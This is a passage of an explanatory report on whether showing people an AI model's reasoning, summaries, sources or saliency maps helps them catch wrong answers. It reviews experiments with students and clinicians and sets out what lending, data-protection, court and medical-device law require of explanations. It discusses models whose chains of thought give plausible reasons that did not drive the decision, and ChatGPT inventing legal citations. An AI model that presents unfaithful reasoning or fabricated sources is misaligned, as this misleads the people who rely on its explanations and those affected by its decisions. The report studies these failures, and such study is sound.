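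Participants' comments suggest another reason. In the full-chain group, 35% described using the model as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-chain group and 29% of the summary group said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's. A loan officer could do the same by making a provisional decision before opening the model's reasoning, but the study didn't test whether asking everyone to do so improves their scores.

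No format gave people a good sense of when they were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was only about 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### The effect of sounding certain

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested how easily the wording of a chain of thought changes people's minds. They showed 68 people a model's answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning was either sound or flawed, and some versions ended with a statement that the model was confident or unsure.

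Participants accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the reasoning ended confidently and 84% when it ended with doubt. The closing sentence, which a developer could add to any chain of thought, therefore affected acceptance at least as much as a mistake in the reasoning did.

In the Miami example, the flawed version places the city in California but still reaches the right answer. Someone who accepted it made the right decision, so acceptance here measures persuasion rather than appropriate reliance. The study also found no significant difference between showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or behind a button, but with only 22 or 23 people in each group, it could have missed a modest effect. It also doesn't settle the question about the law-school experiment's button, which hid the answer instead of the reasoning.

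### Problems the reader can't solve

Reasoning could be most useful, and most dangerous, to people who can't check the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people:

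| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing people a model's full chain of thought raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Overall, these people judged as accurately as those who saw arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments both persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support this only for one-sided arguments.

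People shown the full chain still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. When they rated a chain helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time. They gave these ratings after judging the answer, so the ratings may partly reflect that judgement. Even so, a reader's satisfaction with a chain is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

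The same ratings show how much an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness. Participants were asked whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written after DeepSeek-R1 answered, but for only 56.5% of the chains that DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answer.

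### Arguments for and against

The two-sided display needs no access to the original model's reasoning. After the first model has answered, a second one writes the best case for the answer and the best case against it. For the loan, it might look like this:

- **For refusing:** Debts are 45% of income, above the 40% limit, and the file names no guarantor.
- **Against refusing:** The applicant's brother has offered to "stand surety", which may make him a guarantor under the policy.

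This is meant to help the loan officer notice a wrong refusal, and here it points to the sentence that matters. A chain of thought that left out the brother's offer would give the officer no reason to look for it. But pointing to the sentence doesn't explain why the model refused the loan, and it shouldn't be presented as an explanation.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, this was the only display that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while increasing acceptance of right ones. Acceptance of wrong answers fell modestly, from 54.2% to 46.9%. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference is about seven judgements, and the study needs repeating with more people.

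The two-sided display also has a drawback. The second model must argue against right answers too, and participants accepted fewer of these than they did with the full chain. Whether the display is worthwhile depends on the relative harm of rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one. Suppose a bank checks 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and its staff behave like the participants. With the full chain, they would reject 25 right answers and accept 54 wrong ones. If each mistake costs one unit, the total is 79, and the total with the two-sided display is about the same. If accepting a wrong answer costs five times as much as rejecting a right one, the total is 295 with the full chain and 267 with the two-sided display.

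The benefit also varied with how much people knew. Among participants who thought they might solve a problem with more time, 64.0% of judgements were correct with arguments on both sides, compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 61.5% were correct with arguments on both sides, compared with 80.0% for the answer alone. There were probably few such cases, since the researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. But a counterargument may do more harm than good when the reader already knows the answer, so these results may not carry over to doctors and other professionals.

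## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

Students and members of the public often accepted wrong answers after reading a model's reasoning. Doctors and loan officers know far more about the cases they handle, so they might be harder to mislead. Most of the relevant experiments involve doctors.

### Two rates

Suppose a loan officer and a model would both refuse the same loan. Their agreement doesn't show that the officer relied on the model, because the officer would have refused anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide alone first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. They measure reliance with two rates:

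adoption rate = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

resistance rate = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call the adoption rate relative AI reliance and the resistance rate relative self-reliance. Someone who always follows the model has an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse. Ideally, both rates would be 100%.

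A display can improve the adoption rate without improving the resistance rate. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 members of the public to judge whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME highlights raised the adoption rate from 30% to 39%, but the resistance rate was 72% without highlights and 69% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Answers with sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these rates to study 46 physicians working in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, passes the best extracts to a language model (Llama-4 Scout), and shows the model's answer beside the extracts it cites. Each physician went through 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

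1. The physician answered alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and sources, and rated whether each source supported that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The published counts also allow a fuller breakdown:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
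|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The adoption rate was 64.3% (110/171), and the resistance rate was 64.6% (31/48). Physicians abandoned 23 right answers, 17 of them when CORA was wrong. In the other six, they did so even though CORA had agreed with them, perhaps by mistake.

Physicians rejected correct advice 61 times and lost 17 correct answers by following wrong advice, so in this study they lost more correct answers through too little reliance than through too much. The 17 losses are a different kind of harm, though, because those physicians would have been right without the system.

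Chanda and colleagues place the physicians in the "appropriate reliance" quarter of their chart. The physicians didn't meet the higher standard of Schemmer and colleagues, who require a person with advice to do better than both the person alone and the model alone. CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, so physicians who copied every answer would have averaged 87.5%.

The most important result concerns the sources. Chanda and colleagues divided the disagreements by whether the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's answer:

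| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians gave up their own 77% of the time if CORA was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong, so they had almost stopped telling good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it lacks the fact that settles the question.

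The lower row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The 95% intervals are 17–53% for the physicians who saw support and 79–100% for those who saw none. The intervals don't overlap, so there is probably a real difference, but its size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the difference the sources caused, because Chanda and colleagues observed which sources physicians found supportive and didn't assign good and bad sources at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer and just before deciding whether to switch, so those who already doubted their first answer may have rated them more generously. Some of the right first answers may also have been guesses, which a physician could reasonably give up. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which right and wrong answers would appear with sources that support them, sources that contradict them,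 sources that only match the topic, or no sources.

The rise in accuracy has a similar problem because the study had no parallel control group. Every physician answered alone and then with CORA, so part of the gain may come from looking at the question a second time. No physician saw CORA's answers without the sources, so the study can't show that the sources helped.

A source can also support an answer without having produced it. On a larger set of similar questions, Llama 4 scored only 1.4 percentage points higher with the extracts than without them, so it could answer most of these questions from memory. The model itself listed the extracts it had used, and the study didn't test whether removing them would change its answer.

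In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that quotes its sources beside the text. They rated UroBot as more trustworthy and its sources as easier to verify (84% against 35%). UroBot's recommendations were also more often correct, which may explain some of the trust. The trial's main measures don't show whether the sources helped urologists reject wrong recommendations. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random.

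### Chain of thought for radiologists

The best evidence for showing doctors a chain of thought comes from a randomised trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without advice. Of the other three groups, one saw GPT-4's answer with little or no explanation, another saw its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

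| Display | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no advice | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right. Only the chain of thought produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors.

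The table supports this only in the comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw a chain of thought as when they saw almost no explanation. Errors in the reasoning didn't seem to make them less likely to agree. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time if the chain of thought contained errors and 90.8% of the time if it didn't. If they had been checking the steps carefully, the errors should have made them more doubtful.

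Part of the chain of thought's benefit probably came from better advice. Prompting GPT-4 to reason step by step gave it 16 right answers out of 20 instead of 15. The extra right answer could raise a group's accuracy by up to 5 points, and the total difference between the chain-of-thought and answer-only groups was 7.2 points. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether the advice was right. But it no longer had a significant effect when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this also removed the cases in which advice made the most difference.

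The trial can't measure adoption and resistance rates because the radiologists didn't first make a diagnosis without the model. A radiologist who would have made the same wrong diagnosis without help counts as agreeing with the model.

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, which found that a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a considerable number of errors.

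### Highlights that exposed a bad model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether image highlights protect clinicians from a biased model. The model was an image classifier, not a language model. In their randomised trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants saw patients' symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure.

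Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with highlights on the X-ray. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without highlights and 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point benefit of highlights with the biased models was not statistically significant (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The highlights might help somewhat, but they probably don't undo most of the harm from biased predictions.

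This result is worrying because the highlights revealed the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes highlights on features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Researchers had used LIME to expose a bad text classifier in much the same way, but they were looking for faults in the model. A clinician is examining the patient's lungs for a diagnosis, and may mistake a highlight on a bone for a finding they missed.

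Saliency maps add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues cite another experiment in which heatmaps made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

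### Does expertise protect?

Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
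|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the system's suggestions were right, so experience only made a noticeable difference when they were wrong. Even then, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. They may have been unusually trusting because the system's first suggestions were all right.

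*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a smaller simulation with radiology residents, also found that more training protected against wrong advice. The effect was very large (odds ratio 0.09), but the simulation included only 20 residents.

Neither experiment tested persuasive reasoning, and there is reason to doubt that expertise protects as well against a wrong answer that comes with an argument. The resistance rate in Chanda and colleagues' study is based on 48 decisions in which the physician had first chosen the right answer. Physicians who saw a supportive source gave up that answer in 15 of 23 cases, so if their first answers reflected knowledge, that knowledge was often not enough. Physicians at every level of experience became more accurate with CORA, but 48 decisions are too few to show whether senior physicians resisted wrong advice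 better.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check. This suggests that expertise helps mainly by letting people check the answer easily without the trace. A dermatologist who sees rosacea every week can dismiss a bad answer about it, whatever the sources appear to show. With a rare disease, the same dermatologist may have little except the sources to judge by, and rare diseases are a common reason to consult the system. To test this explanation, researchers would need to give experts and beginners the same wrong answers, with and without a persuasive trace, on familiar and unfamiliar cases.

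General training about AI doesn't reliably make up for a lack of knowledge of the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Those who received ChatGPT recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who received recommendations without errors. The physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

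A plain warning may work better than more explanation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light shows physicians which answers to doubt without explaining how ChatGPT reached them. The trial didn't compare it with a chain of thought or sources, so which works best is still unknown.

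### Judges and fraud analysts

There is little evidence from outside medicine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, describes research on decision aids in law as "still in its infancy". Most of the evidence it summarises concerns risk scores in criminal cases. The first randomised trial in real courts, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on the main outcomes, and the review finds no sign that judges rely too much on the scores.

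This is mildly reassuring about judges but reveals little about traces. A risk score is a number, so a judge can disregard it without answering an argument. A language model's draft judgment, with reasons and citations in the usual legal style, might be harder to disregard.

In finance, the experiments closest to the loan example involve fraud analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) and *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) each had three professional analysts review card or payment transactions. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with a fraud model's score, or the data and score with an explanation from LIME or one of two methods designed for decision trees. The fraud model was not a language model.

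The design is more realistic than that of most experiments because the analysts were doing their normal job, and the 2021 experiment used real transactions that were hard for the model to classify. But there were only three analysts, so one unusual analyst would account for a third of the data. The 2021 experiment measured speed, accuracy, false alarms and the share of fraud caught, but these measures don't show how often an explanation led an analyst to abandon a correct decision.

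A bank could measure how its loan officers respond to a model's advice by recording a provisional decision, showing the advice, and recording the final decision. It would compare officers who see only the model's answer with officers who also see its chain of thought. The main difficulty is that this takes many loan files. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was right and the system wrong in only 6.5% of decisions. At that rate, the bank would need about 1,500 decisions for each display to get 100 that test whether officers resist wrong advice.

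Planting wrong advice would reduce the number. Schemmer and colleagues chose their hotel reviews so that the model was wrong half the time. But loan officers who notice so many errors may become more suspicious than usual, which would inflate the resistance rate. Asking for a provisional decision could have the same effect, because people may defend an answer once they have given it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors much less after the doctors had formed their own hypothesis. The bank would therefore need to test the procedure it intends to use. If officers normally open the model's answer first, a good result from officers who first decided alone wouldn't show that the normal procedure is safe.

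## What law and supervisors require of an explanation

A bank that refuses a loan usually owes the applicant an explanation, however it reached the decision, and the law sets what the explanation must contain. Some duties require the true reasons, and to give those the bank needs a faithful trace of how the decision was made. Others require only grounds that somebody can check. A merely plausible trace can sometimes supply these, as could a person or program that had no part in the decision.

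### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, give an American lender 30 days from a completed application to tell the applicant the result. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or a notice of the right to request them, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* notes that the lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failing score.

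The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, publishes an official commentary on the rule. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so stating "length of residence" is enough.

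A case from July 2026 shows how a plausible reason can break this rule. In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank turned down a mortgage applicant with a strong credit score and steady pay because it couldn't tell whether the income would continue, given the applicant's immigration status. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal said no, because the current income was sufficient, and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead.

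For lenders that use scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways to pick the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. These can give different reasons, as in this invented example:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
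|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 10 | 25 | 32 |
| Guarantor | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Length of employment | 12 | 14 | 24 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list the guarantor and the debts under one method, and the debts and length of employment under the other. Saliency scores have the same baseline problem, but here the regulator accepts both baselines.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which a language model doesn't have. The commentary allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, so a bank could argue for SHAP, which also compares the applicant with an average. The bank would still have to show that the scores were accurate.

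If a person makes the decision, the reasons must instead relate to the factors in the file that this person actually reviewed. Suppose the model recommends refusal because of the address, but the loan officer ignores the recommendation, works through the policy and refuses because of the debts. "Debts" is then a true reason, though it probably wouldn't be if the officer only signed off the model's recommendation. If a score neither approves nor refuses an application and a person then refuses it, the commentary requires reasons from both the scoring and the person's review. That rule seems the closest match for an officer who takes the model's advice into account.

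### Guidance on complex models

In May 2022 the CFPB published a circular on credit decisions made by complex algorithms. As ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, the CFPB ruled out the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a second circular, from 2023, it told lenders not to rely on the reasons printed in its sample forms if those weren't the real reasons.

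The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and argues that lawyers can still use them in litigation.

The commentary still requires an accurate description of the factors despite the withdrawal, because the circulars only interpreted the regulation. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three key changes listed in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) don't concern refusal notices. One of them effectively ends liability under the Act for rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. This may make faithful reasons more valuable, because someone who suspects discrimination will have more need of evidence about what the lender actually used.

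The best documented case in finance involves car loans. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes lenders whose credit models sometimes used more than a thousand variables. The lenders hadn't validated that their method of picking reasons was accurate, and examiners told them to test it. The CFPB accepts explanation methods applied after the decision, as long as lenders can validate them.

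The examiners reported only that the lenders couldn't show that the reasons were true, not that any applicant had received a false one. They made these findings before the CFPB withdrew the circulars the findings cite, so it isn't clear that examiners would be as strict now. The standard is still sensible, and a bank could meet it with the experiments described earlier, for example by changing the supposed principal reason in a sample of files and checking whether the decisions change.

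Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado's law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, although a federal court order currently restricts its enforcement. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, companies must make further disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision. People can also ask for the data used, correct it, and request a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Federal refusal notices can satisfy the disclosure duty if they also meet the state's requirements.

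### Trading explanation for performance

Supervisors also want explanations so that they can judge whether a bank understands the risks of its own models. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines this use. The paper was published by the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, but it gives its authors' views and is not binding.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines on model risk from five countries. Most of the guidelines don't mention explainability, but they imply it by requiring banks to document a model's logic, have independent staff validate it and question results that make no sense. The guidelines are also stricter for riskier models, and a model that nobody can explain is likely to be rated high-risk. They note that explanations therefore matter most for the models that are hardest to explain.

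The paper acknowledges that SHAP, LIME and written reasoning can all misrepresent how a model reached its output. For complex models, it suggests requiring several methods together. Agreement between methods could still be misleading, because in the GPT-2 experiments several scoring methods agreed more with each other than with the measured effects.

Its boldest proposal is to let banks use a model that falls somewhat short of the explanation standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. In return, banks would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, add human oversight and be ready to switch it off. For calculating the capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit such models to certain types of risk.

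This trade-off is reasonable for a bank's internal risk estimates but works less well for refusals, because stability tests don't show whether a model's reasons are the right ones. A model that always gives lower scores to the same district would easily pass them. American lenders couldn't rely on this trade-off for refusal notices, because Regulation B makes no exception for accurate models.

### The customer with very good credit

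The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people subject to automated decisions have a right to under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

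The company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it supplied, including a score, indicated that she had very good credit, but the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information was "contrary to the facts". This is the clearest dispute over an unfaithful explanation, though the Court of Justice only interpreted the law and left the facts to the Austrian courts.

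An expert in Vienna had proposed that the company disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

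According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also favour such statements for consumers. Our loan applicant might read, "The bank would have approved the loan if your debts had been 1,600 a month or less, or if you had had a guarantor."

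This form of explanation would distinguish the two invented loan models with identical saliency maps, because the applicant would need both changes only under Model B. An American notice could accurately list the same two factors in both cases, because it doesn't have to state how they combine. The European statement is more useful to the applicant, and the bank can test it by running the model on the changed file.

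If a company claims that the details of an explanation are a trade secret or contain other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. This is a sensible compromise, but the person may have to rely on an official to check an explanation that she can't verify herself.

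The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender can't easily avoid it by having someone sign the letter, because the Court held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if an officer actually makes the decision, the right may not apply.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. Article 86 covers significant adverse decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from certain high-risk systems, even when a person makes the final decision. These systems include ones that assess people's credit, decide on public benefits or help judges interpret the law. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other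 EU law doesn't already provide it.

This may demand less than the GDPR does. A bank could describe the system's role by saying that the model summarised the file and recommended refusal, and that an officer then checked the debts against the policy. That account of the bank's procedure could be accurate even if nobody knew why the model recommended refusal.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether that date still holds. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right already applies. However, the rules that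 determine which systems count as high-risk are in the delayed part, so the right may not cover any systems until December 2027. The safer course for a bank is to be ready to answer requests now.

### Filings prepared with AI

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that evidence supports the factual claims or is likely to. The rule requires checkable grounds, regardless of how the lawyer or the lawyer's software came up with the argument.

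The New York lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented citations broke this rule, and in June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Looking up the cases would have helped them, but a faithful account of how ChatGPT had produced the citations would not have.

Some judges have added their own rules. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr, in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI for a filing or that a person had checked its output against printed reports or a traditional legal database. The rule rightly requires a source outside the model, so a second answer from the same model would not satisfy it.

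### Software that advises doctors

American medical law also requires grounds that a professional can check, but only as a condition of an exemption. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

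Software that fails a condition counts as a medical device. It isn't banned, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may require evidence that it is safe and effective. A program that reads chest X-rays is a device however good its saliency maps are.

The FDA revised its guidance on such software in January 2026. To meet the last condition, the guidance recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The software should also show the patient information it used and point out anything missing. Software for urgent decisions is poorly suited to this condition because the clinician has no time for a review. The revision relaxed an earlier position by allowing some software to give a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

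The condition concerns what a clinician is able to review, but it doesn't guarantee that the review will work. In the dermatology experiment, physicians could read the sources, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones. A hospital that meets the legal condition may still need to test whether its doctors catch mistakes.

In the best-known American dispute in health care, families of patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a prediction program to cut off payment for care after hospital stays. The insurer's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the breach-of-contract claims to go ahead. The case depends on who or what made the decisions, and a refusal letter with sound medical reasons wouldn't show that.

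### Would the four displays satisfy these duties?

The table gives my reading of how well each display would meet these requirements. None of the sources discussed here reports a ruling by a regulator or court on the use of these displays for language models.

| Display | US refusal notice | EU explanation under the GDPR | Independent review by a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Could supply the factors, if the bank has validated the scores | Not alone, because it doesn't show which changes would alter the result | Shows which facts had high scores, but not the medical argument |
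| Chain of thought | Only if tests confirm that the stated factors drove the decision | Only if it is short and describes the procedure actually applied | Useful if the clinician can check each step against the record and sources |
| Training-data view | No, because past files aren't factors in this application | No, and it could expose other people's data | Can help describe the data behind the software, but not justify a recommendation |
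| Solver's proof | Yes, if the solver made the decision | Yes, if the bank puts it in a few plain sentences | Yes, if it also shows the source of each medical rule |

The chain of thought varies most between the columns. Suppose the model refused the loan because of the address but wrote a correct argument about the debt limit. A similar argument about a patient could help a doctor, and a lawyer could file one in court after verifying it. But in a refusal notice, the debt argument would give a false reason, because the bank's system didn't act on the debts.

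A solver's proof comes closest to satisfying every duty, as long as the solver makes the decision. Even then, the bank could wrongly refuse an applicant and still report the reason accurately. In the case of the brother who offered to "stand surety", the notice would give "no guarantor" as a reason. That is accurate in the sense that Regulation B requires, because the solver did base its decision on it. It is also specific enough for the applicant to reply that the file contains the brother's offer.
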